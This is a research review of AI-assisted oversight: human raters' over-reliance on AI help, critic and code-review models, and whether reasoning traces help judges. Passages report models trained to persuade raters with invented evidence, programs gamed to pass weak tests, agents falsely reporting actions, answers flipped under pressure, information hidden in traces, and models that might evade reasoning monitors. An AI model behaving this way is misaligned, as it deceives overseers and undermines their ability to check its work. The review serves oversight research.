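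In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The AI answered "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information. This reply is labeled deceptive in the answer key, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's leading candidate answer was that the reply was truthful because the AI did not have the information. Its alternative was based on the earlier answer's implication that the user was male. Two of the three raters who had this help chose the wrong answer.

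Raters can also accept a wrong answer while they still have doubts. In another example, an AI trading agent told its manager about an insider tip but played down its influence on the trade. The unassisted raters correctly said that the message was not deceptive, with confidence scores of 75%, 75% and 50%. All three raters who saw candidate answers called it deceptive, although their confidence was only 50%, 25% and 50%.

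Subtasks can steer a rater because the AI chooses the questions. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Subtasks can mislead raters even when the AI's own answer is correct. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about other people's birth years, but raters saw only its subtasks. They started from different intermediate facts and arrived at three different wrong directors.

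Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found an even more serious problem with subtasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to divide the work and combine the answers. For 17 items about deception, every combined answer was wrong. The model had split the conversations by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice, and no subtask covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later had their model explain how each subtask related to the overall goal.

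Showing raters candidate answers did less harm in Xu and colleagues' study. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to each of 122 questions on which its confidence was low. The raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second rise could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because raters adopted the AI's suggestion in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong. But the raters did no worse than they would have alone, so the result does not meet the stricter definition used here. The second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was wrong, which may have offset some of the harm.

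Rishub Jain led or co-led all three studies, so they are not fully independent. All three also used online workers who were not experts in the subjects. Experts might resist wrong help better, but *EduPanel* (2026) gives little reason to assume they would do so reliably. In that study, experts checked the output of an AI judge for teaching videos and caught only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in it.

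### Training can make errors more convincing

An answer can also persuade a rater without separate help. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 study of RLHF, each answer to a reading question came with an argument for it. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One rater cited an answer's made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with it.

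The shortened stories described at the start of the report weakened those reading experiments, but Wen and colleagues also tested programming, which involved no stories. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. RLHF barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

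The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of a student's three to five tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated control flow, so students had to depend more on their tests.

This experiment did not use people's verdicts directly as the training signal. It rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because the students mostly wrote simple tests. This rule predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). But it gave the model an unusually direct incentive to write programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones. The result shows what can happen when a model trains against a weak check, though it may exaggerate the effect of training on ordinary human ratings.

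Critic training could create a similar incentive. If a critic's reward depends on raters' approval, an explanation that convinces them of a nonexistent flaw gets the same reward as one that reveals a real flaw. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model's wrong answers misled raters far less often.

### Showing evidence or both sides

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports showing raters evidence without a verdict. Participants checked AI-generated answers about documents using the full text, passages found by a simple search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. With the passages, they were about as accurate as with the full text, and faster. They were also fast with the explanations, but they trusted the AI too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

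However, explanations do not always cause over-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who read a language model's explanation agreed with the AI most often when it was right (89.2%) and recovered most often when it was wrong (47.5%).

The type of question may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Checking a factual claim usually requires a source that the reader does not have. If this is right, a critic's explanation should do less harm when the critic quotes the passage or runs the test that proves its point. Even on the LSAT, participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

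The evidence for showing raters both sides is less consistent. Debate did not help Jain and colleagues' raters, but it made human judges more accurate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A simpler way to show both sides is to list alternative answers. Xu and colleagues noticed that their raters favoured the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order, but raters still rarely found the right one when the model preferred another. Unlike a good debate, a list of answers does not give raters a reason to reject the more persuasive side.

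### Judging before seeing the help

Raters who commit to a verdict before they see any help can compare that help with their own opinion. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach, citing earlier research in which making people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance.

The likely drawback is that people then change too few of their ratings. The experts in *EduPanel* revised only 17% of their ratings when the AI's output was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error. Many noticed something wrong with the AI's output but kept their own rating. That may be sensible if the rating was already right, but the 17% figure suggests that good advice often had no effect either.

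Merely prompting people to think may do little to improve their judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts with people who were looking for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. A prompt about the plan's assumptions led to better judgements than a "what if" prompt, but neither was clearly better than no prompt.

### Sending cases to whoever is likelier to be right

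A developer can choose which items people judge, instead of helping them with every item. All three larger studies tested this. In the table, the figures for people are based on the majority or most common verdict among several raters. The last column shows the accuracy of a perfect rule, which would pick the right verdict whenever either the people or the AI had reached it.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Divided by confidence | Perfect rule |
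|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 79.1% |

Xu and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. The gain in the last row uses one confidence measure, with all test items pooled. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, model and kind of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, these rules did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of people and AI.

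The rule worked best in fact-checking because the AI's confidence there was a good indicator of when it was wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating GPT-5-mini's right answers from its wrong ones. An AI can also give the same wrong answer every time, as Sonnet did in all five attempts on 39 unsafe household instructions. The raters had judged these items correctly, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer.

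Another possibility is to divide the work between people and AI by the kind of question. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people noticed social manipulation, such as an AI steering a researcher towards revealing an email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written instructions for a language model that assigned each question to a person or an AI. This did no better than using the AI alone, so the patterns apparently did not hold in the new tasks.

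People can still improve the verdicts if a developer can tell which cases to give them. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlapped more with each other than either model's did with the raters'. A perfect rule for choosing between the two models' verdicts would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for choosing between one model's verdicts and those of unassisted people.

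AI help can reduce this advantage before any rule is applied. When raters had seen Sonnet's candidate answers, dividing the work by confidence gave an accuracy of 67.4% instead of 67.9%. The difference is small because the rule mostly kept the AI's answers, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, help lowered the combined system's accuracy by 7.2 points. A developer who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes therefore needs to test the help and the division of work together, and to keep some unassisted ratings for comparison.

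## Critics in everyday use

When a critic works on ordinary data, nobody has a list of the errors it should find. Developers can still record what people do with its comments, though these records are easier to count than to interpret.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to audit ChatGPT training answers that had been rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critiques did so for 6% of "flawless" answers overall.

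A critic with any skill picks out answers that are worse than average, so the first figure would probably be higher even if the contractors had never seen the critiques.

The two figures also don't show which method finds more bad answers overall. If CriticGPT reported a problem in half of all answers, contractors would have downgraded 24% of that half, or 12% of all answers. If it reported a problem in a quarter of them, contractors would have downgraded 6% of all answers, the same as for the second raters.

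The audit does support using a critic to choose which answers to re-check, since raters lowered their rating four times as often when CriticGPT had picked the answer. The team could improve the selection by starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highly, which more often pointed to a real problem and less often to an invented one. Giving raters the same answers without the critiques would have shown how much the critiques changed their judgement.

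### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT read short, self-contained programs, but programmers at work mostly review *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a larger program. Trębacz and colleagues trained a reviewer for these as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

A reviewer that sees only the changed lines often lacks the information it needs. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who changes the end of a notification's name from "completed" to "done" to tidy up. The program still compiles, but other programs that wait for the old name stop receiving the notification.

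OpenAI's reviewer can read all of a project's files and run code. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. Access to all the files and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. Engineers judged the comments in this comparison, and Trębacz admits in the talk that even very experienced ones found it hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was right.

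Some of the context a reviewer needs is known only to a few colleagues. Teams can now write it down as rules for the reviewer, for example that a certain name must not change. Srikanth tested this on a mix of known rule violations and harmless changes. The reviewer found 98% of the violations with the rules and 58.3% without them, which shows that it can apply a rule somebody has already thought of. Broadly worded rules easily led to unnecessary comments.

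In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Since the same model writes and reviews, it might miss its own typical mistakes or learn to write code that gets past the review. The team watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in the two kinds of code, and considers it similarly effective on both. This is a weak safeguard, because a bug the model cannot detect leads to no comment and so does not lower the 46%.

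### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's reviewer deliberately reports fewer problems than it could. In symbols, the rule for the value of a comment from the start of the report is

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

where p is the chance that the comment is right, S is what the reader saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless edit. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15:

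| Comment | Saving if right | Chance it is right | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug that would take an hour to fix later | 60 minutes | 50% | +12.5 |
| The same bug, with weaker evidence | 60 minutes | 30% | −2.5 |
| Clumsy code that works | 10 minutes | 90% | −2.5 |
| A possible outage | 40 hours | 5% | +95.8 |

A comment is worth making if p is greater than

(V + F) / (S + F).

This threshold is 25/75, or 33%, for the one-hour bug and about 1% for the outage. A reviewer that uses the same cut-off for all comments will therefore either bother people with trivial ones or fail to mention possible disasters.

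The time it takes to check a comment can matter as much as the chance that the comment is right. Trębacz describes several times when a comment looked wrong but turned out, after an hour's work, to be right. If V is 60 minutes, the threshold for the one-hour bug rises to 100%, so checking even a comment that is certain to be right saves no time overall.

During training, an automatic verifier checks the answering model's code and no person reads its reports, so V is close to zero. If a false alarm does as much harm as one lost minute, the threshold for the one-hour bug falls below 2%, and the verifier should report almost anything suspicious. The verifier can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in everyday use must infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the verifier and the reviewer as separate models to train. They warn that a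 model trained too hard to pass a verifier's checks may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, so false alarms also do harm in training.

### Finding known bugs on a small budget

The theoretical case for critics assumes that finding a flaw takes less work than avoiding it. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by varying how much text the reviewer could generate while thinking. They used human-confirmed comments from an earlier reviewer as the standard.

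The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the text that Codex had needed to write the code. A bigger budget mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, where it fell faster as the budget shrank. The advantage of checking over writing is therefore smaller for model-written code, where developers will need it most as models write more of the code.

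The test probably overstates the reviewer's ability to find bugs. An earlier model had been able to find every bug on the list, so the list lacked bugs that such models tend to miss.

### What an accepted comment proves

Outside researchers and competing companies have since counted how often developers accept AI comments in public projects, but they define acceptance differently. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments and counted a comment as accepted if someone had marked its discussion as resolved. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, used a language model to check whether the code's author had dealt with the problem by the time the change was merged. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, classified developers' replies to the review tool CodeRabbit.

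| Measure | Copilot | Cursor | Codex | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | 72.9% | 67.2% | 54.8% | – |
| Dealt with before the merge (Zhao) | 46.7% | 78.1% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Accepted, among comments with a reply (Lin and colleagues) | – | – | – | 36.4% |

Copilot is ahead of Cursor by six points on the first measure and behind by 31 on the second. The studies covered different projects, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and Zhao's figures come from the company that sells Cursor. Still, comparing acceptance rates from different studies requires checking how each study counted them.

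A stricter measure gives a much lower figure. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, counted how often a reviewer's proposed replacement code ended up in the final program. This happened to 16.6% of the AI reviewers' proposals and 56.5% of the human reviewers'.

Some rejected comments are correct. Zhao counts every unresolved comment as a false positive, but Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them. In Zhong and colleagues' sample of unused AI proposals, 28.7% were incorrect, but for another 24.0% the developer had chosen a different fix, so the AI may well have been right about the problem. Lin and colleagues attribute 42% of rejections to valid suggestions that did not fit the developer's plans or taste. For example, one developer did not want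 error handling in a prototype.

Some accepted comments are also wrong. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran a reviewer on 15 programming tasks whose solutions already passed every test, and the reviewer raised issues in 8 of them. Imbue reports that acting on review comments occasionally breaks working code. Convenience also affects which comments developers accept. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of acceptance was whether the comment included code that the developer could apply directly, and developers were less likely to act on long comments.

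A low rate of complaints is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The reviewer's agents search for bugs and then check one another's findings, which should reduce false alarms. But this measure counts every finding that engineers don't mark as correct, even if they never responded to it. Lin and colleagues identified 7,570 false positives from developers' replies to CodeRabbit's comments. That is 24% of the comments that got a reply but only 2.3% of all comments, because more than 90% got no reply. Neither percentage is the true error rate, since developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

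Acceptance rates become less reliable once a developer optimises for them. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 20 bugs and people judge every comment correctly. A reviewer that makes 30 comments and finds 15 of the bugs has an acceptance rate of 50%. One that reports only the five most obvious bugs has a rate of 100% but misses the other 15. Cursor has long released changes to its reviewer if they raised the share of comments that programmers acted on. That share alone cannot show whether the reviewer is finding more bugs, but Zhao reports that it has done so as its rate has risen, so it has not simply become more selective.

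### Searching for missed bugs

When a critic misses a bug, it leaves no comment for anyone to accept or reject. Trębacz warns that some people already take a favourable review as proof that code is safe. Researchers can find out what a critic misses by running it on old changes that later turned out to be faulty.

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how the software company Datadog ran Codex on past code changes that had contributed to real incidents. The engineers responsible for each incident judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in about 22% of cases. Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so the comments would have added something. However, the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have at the time. OpenAI, which sells Codex, also published the result as a customer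 story.

Roman Gushchin ran a larger test with Sashiko, a system that uses a general model to review changes to the Linux kernel. According to *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. This is stronger evidence of recall than OpenAI's budget test because the list of bugs did not come from an earlier version of the critic, though it still includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

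Kernel developers disagree about whether Sashiko is precise enough. bexelbie (2026) recounts in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* that Andrew Morton wanted to make its reviews mandatory for one part of the kernel, citing a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, and that the rate per comment was worse. The two rates can differ widely. For example, if each review had three comments and each comment independently had a 26% chance of being right, about 60% of reviews would contain at least one correct comment, but developers would have to read nearly three false alarms for every real bug.

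The most useful evidence would show whether programs end up with fewer bugs. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer of the changes made at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no figure, and better code-writing models could have had the same effect. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared 1.02 million pull requests from before and after projects adopted AI reviewers. According to the summary in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), decisions were faster under some patterns of adoption, but review quality was no better. However, the pull-request study measured quality by warning signs in the review process and did not count the bugs that got through.

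## Experiments on judging answers without the reasoning behind them

A critic that sees only the finished answer lacks the reasoning trace, the sources the answering model read and the record of the commands it ran. This matters most for flaws that leave no sign in the answer.

### What it takes to see a flaw

A critic can find some flaws from the answer alone. Suppose the answering model's advice to the user in the mountain hut is to add three minutes to the usual six, and then to take the eggs out after eight. The two instructions contradict each other, and a critic can point this out without any knowledge of boiling water.

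Other flaws need outside evidence to detect. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answers 1958, while the answer key has 1957. Nothing about "1958" looks wrong, so a critic has to know the date or look it up. In the reasoning trace, the model mentions that some sources might say 1957, which would give the critic a reason to look.

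A flaw can also lie in how the model arrived at its answer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes medical agents that must check a patient's laboratory result before ordering treatment. An agent that skips the check but happens to place the right order can produce the same final message, word for word, as one that did check. An agent can also report an order it never submitted, just as a coding agent can say that all tests passed when it ran none. A judge can settle such cases only with a record of the agent's actions.

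### The same answers with and without the trace

Tu and colleagues measured what a judge gains from seeing the reasoning trace. They had one model answer 500 questions from each of several collections and had other models judge whether the answers were right. Each judge saw only the question and answer in one condition, and also saw the trace in the other. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" if not, without writing out its own reasoning.

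The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% of them were right. Each cell gives two shares of all the answers, the first without the trace and the second with it.

| Judge | Answers approved | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 65.8% | 3.6% → 1.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
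| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 23.4% → 22.0% | 2.6% → 4.0% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 34.6% → 18.0% | 2.0% → 5.8% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 22.0% → 5.8% | 2.2% → 10.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

Reading the trace mostly made Qwen3-8B, the weakest of these judges, more lenient. For 34% of the answers, it correctly withheld approval before reading the trace and wrongly gave it afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that mistake for only 0.6% of the answers, and for 16.6% the trace led it to withdraw a mistaken approval.

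The trace improved Claude's judgments overall, but it also led Claude to reject 44% of the right answers, up from 9% without it. The table's figure of 10.2% looks smaller because it is a share of all answers, and only 23.2% of those were right. If we treat each rejection as a reported flaw, the trace raised Claude's recall from 71% to 92% and lowered its precision from 96% to 87%. That may suit a developer who wants to screen out false statements, but not someone who needs to keep the good answers. Of the four judges in the table, only Claude with the trace beat the 76.8% accuracy that a judge would get by rejecting every answer.

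The benefit also depended on which model had written the trace. Claude's correct verdicts on Natural Questions were:

| Answering model | Right answers | Claude without the trace | Claude with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

Claude approved 63% of the wrong answers when it saw DeepSeek-V3.1's traces, compared with 12% when it saw the answers alone. The traces also misled the other five judges tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suspect that these traces look plausible and well structured even when they lead to a wrong answer, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, traces help judges least when the answers come from more capable models, whose answers people most need help judging.

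On math problems, comparing a judge's accuracy with and without the reasoning trace can easily mislead. Seeing the trace raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on simple school problems from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94% of the answers were right, and the judge approved 99% of them. On competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, seeing the trace lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%, and it approved 84% of the wrong answers.

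All the judges date from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger judges exist now, and one that can reason before it replies would probably examine a trace more carefully. But today's answering models also write more convincing traces, so it is hard to say whether the judges or the answering models have improved more.

### Fluency and truth

Tu and colleagues then altered the traces to find out what influenced the judges. To disturb the flow, they inserted four sentences of true but irrelevant general knowledge, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To test the effect of truth separately, they made one or more of these sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

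The table gives the share of answers approved when the sentences were at the start of the trace. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Original trace | True sentences added | One made false | Several made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

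The added sentences are irrelevant to the answers, but true ones alone still cut approval by 30 percentage points for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. Making one of them false cut approval by only another two points for Qwen3-8B and five for GPT-4o, and further false statements had no consistent effect, so the interruption evidently mattered more than the falsehood.

Position mattered too. When the true sentences came at the end of the trace, Qwen3-8B's approval fell only to 86.0% and GPT-4o's to 39.2%.

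When the reasoning broke off to mention Mount Everest, DeepSeek-V3.1 approved only 1% of the answers, so it rejected nearly all the correct ones. Such an interruption gives a judge some reason to doubt the model, but training against judges this sensitive to how a trace reads would be risky, because an answering model could get more answers approved by writing smoother traces.

### What clinical judges needed to see

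A reasoning trace is the model's own account of its work, while a log records its actions and the responses it received. Ghafouri's study, published in November 2026, separated reasoning traces from logs. Two open models worked as agents in a simulated hospital record system, looking up results and submitting orders. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. The errors included orders for the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, skipped laboratory checks and invented results.

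Six open models judged the runs. Ghafouri scored them by

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but a Δ of 0. If an error doesn't change the judge's input, the judge will flag the faulty run and its original equally often, so Δ will again be 0 on average, regardless of the judge's size or training.

These are the averages for judges told to examine each step:

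| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges who saw only the answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and did no better than chance, even when the error had changed the answer. They had nothing to check a reported laboratory value against. Showing judges the system's responses let them check the value and also removed most of the false alarms.

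The agent's reasoning did not help overall. For misreported laboratory values, it lowered Δ by 0.18, to 0.45. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had noticed that a reported value contradicted the record but approved the run anyway.

Fixed rules caught some errors more reliably than models did. The benchmark's own grader, which compares results with reference solutions, accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, while a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught all of them. Across all eight types of error, the checker found 71% and a majority vote of the judges found 87%, but together they found 97%.

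Agents also occasionally reached the right result by a wrong route in runs that had not been altered. The checker flagged nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never fetched the result that would justify this. The tasks were short, and the checker finds only violations of its own rules, so longer tasks may hide more of these errors. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real error.

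### When the trace and the answer disagree

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found that a model's reasoning trace can reach the right result while the model gives a wrong answer under pressure. They asked Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions and then challenged its answers eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included expressing doubt, appealing to experts and suggesting wrong answers.

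One question was where in the throat tonsillar tissue commonly lies. The right option was C, between two folds at the back of the mouth. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C. It then told the user that the answer was D. A critic that sees only the answer needs to know some anatomy to object, but one that also sees the trace only has to notice that the answer contradicts the trace's conclusion.

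On one set of 700 general-knowledge questions, the model changed 67 right answers to wrong ones. In 34 of these cases, the trace still supported the right option when the answer first changed. With the reasoning mode switched off, the model changed 179 right answers to wrong ones, and its written reasoning still supported the right option in only 23 of those cases.

Switching reasoning on raised the number of mismatches between what the model works out and what it answers from 23 to 34. It also cut the other cases, where the written reasoning no longer supported the right option either, from 156 to 33, and this drop accounts for most of the rise in the percentage of mismatches. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap, but these counts seem to support a weaker claim.

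A language model judged which option each trace supported. GPT-4o then checked 100 of the mismatches. It agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one, so most of the mismatches are real.

On the general-knowledge questions, having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 56% of the cases where it was applied, and corrected a wrong answer in 13%. After several rounds of pressure, the trace also contained the wrong option that the user had suggested, and the rewritten answer often adopted it. A mismatch between trace and answer is therefore a good reason for a critic to flag the answer, but the trace is a poor source for the correction.

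The reverse also happens, when answers improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse. In Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, a model had to find the best move in a chess position after estimating the chance of winning with several candidates. A chess engine could check these estimates. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Best move found | Average error in winning chances | Chose the move it had rated highest |
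|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example traces | 21.2% | 31 points | 96% |
| The same, then rewards for the right move | 53.4% | 45 points | 72% |
| The same, then rewards for the move and for claims in the trace | 53.6% | 22 points | 98% |

Checking only the moves would have shown nothing but improvement from the second kind of training, even though the model came to ignore its own ratings in more than a quarter of positions. Rewarding the intermediate claims prevented this without reducing accuracy, and the researchers report the same pattern for school mathematics. This remedy requires a program that can check each claim, which is available for chess and arithmetic but rarely for advice or essays.

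### Whether a trace shows what drove the answer

A trace can be *unfaithful*, which means that it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which this can happen:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it afterwards.
- The model needs to write the text in order to compute the answer, but the words do not describe that computation.
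- The model encodes information in its choice or order of words, where an ordinary reader will not find it.

Researchers test for justification after the fact by putting a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and checking whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint's influence. They test whether the written steps affect the answer by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. They test for hidden information by rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning and seeing whether the model's performance drops.

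Researchers disagree about how to interpret hint tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A mention also doesn't prove that the hint had any influence, because the model may repeat it only to reject it. Mentions are also difficult to detect. When the open model gpt-oss-20b marked traces as acknowledging the hint, human annotators agreed in only 36% of cases.

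Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of each step directly. They cut a trace off after a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The importance of a step is then

P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it).

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, and the two steps read almost alike. In the first, it wondered whether it had set up the problem wrongly, and this changed nothing. In the second, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

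Hints made the written reasoning largely irrelevant to the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts that most readers blamed on the narrator, and added a hint that the narrator was not to blame. The hint raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The share of its reasoning traces with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%, because the answer was mostly fixed before the reasoning began.

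They then tested whether models could pick out the important steps, about 2% of the total, by reading the trace. Untrained judges did poorly, so the researchers trained critics for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each critic ranked highest. In traces that led to a wrong answer, 55 to 60% of these steps were important, close to the practical limit of about 62%. In traces that led to a right answer, only 8 to 16% were, although the limit was 72%.

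Models often introduced the error when they stated the final answer. That step is easy to recognise, which may explain the better result for wrong answers. The traces came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

Importance in this sense also differs from correctness. A step can be logically necessary and still score zero if the model would have produced it anyway. A critic that reads a trace can therefore still show a rater that a statement in it is false, but it has much less basis for attributing the answer to that statement.

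### Traces that outsiders cannot read

The traces in these experiments came from open models, whose complete output anyone can study. Developers of closed models often withhold the raw trace. According to Davies and Bearman, they do this mainly because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the finished answer leaves out. If users get only a summary, it may omit the detail that a critic needs, such as the remark about 1957.

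Some outsiders get access to raw traces by arrangement. Developers shared those of their internal models with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, during a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access where a specific safety question justifies it. Davies and Bearman want developers to extend such access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators, who could then check the developers' claims about their traces.

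Access to a model's reasoning may become less useful if models do less of their reasoning in readable text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning down. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but said its reasoning traces were still legible and informative.

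Developers who monitor agents for harmful behaviour face the same choice, since a monitor can read the agent's reasoning, its actions or both. Davies and Bearman consider reasoning one of the most valuable sources for monitors, but recommend regularly measuring how much it adds beyond the actions alone. OpenAI has cautioned that, under adversarial conditions, its Astra models might evade monitors that read their reasoning.

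### Training answers to be easy to check

A developer can train the answering model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of giving the critic more information. OpenAI researchers tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model only to get the right result. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors who had 45 seconds per solution got slower and less accurate at judging them.

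The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small *verifier* estimates whether a solution is correct. A much larger *prover* writes solutions meant to convince the verifier, which should be correct when it plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the sneaky role. The verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, the prover trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

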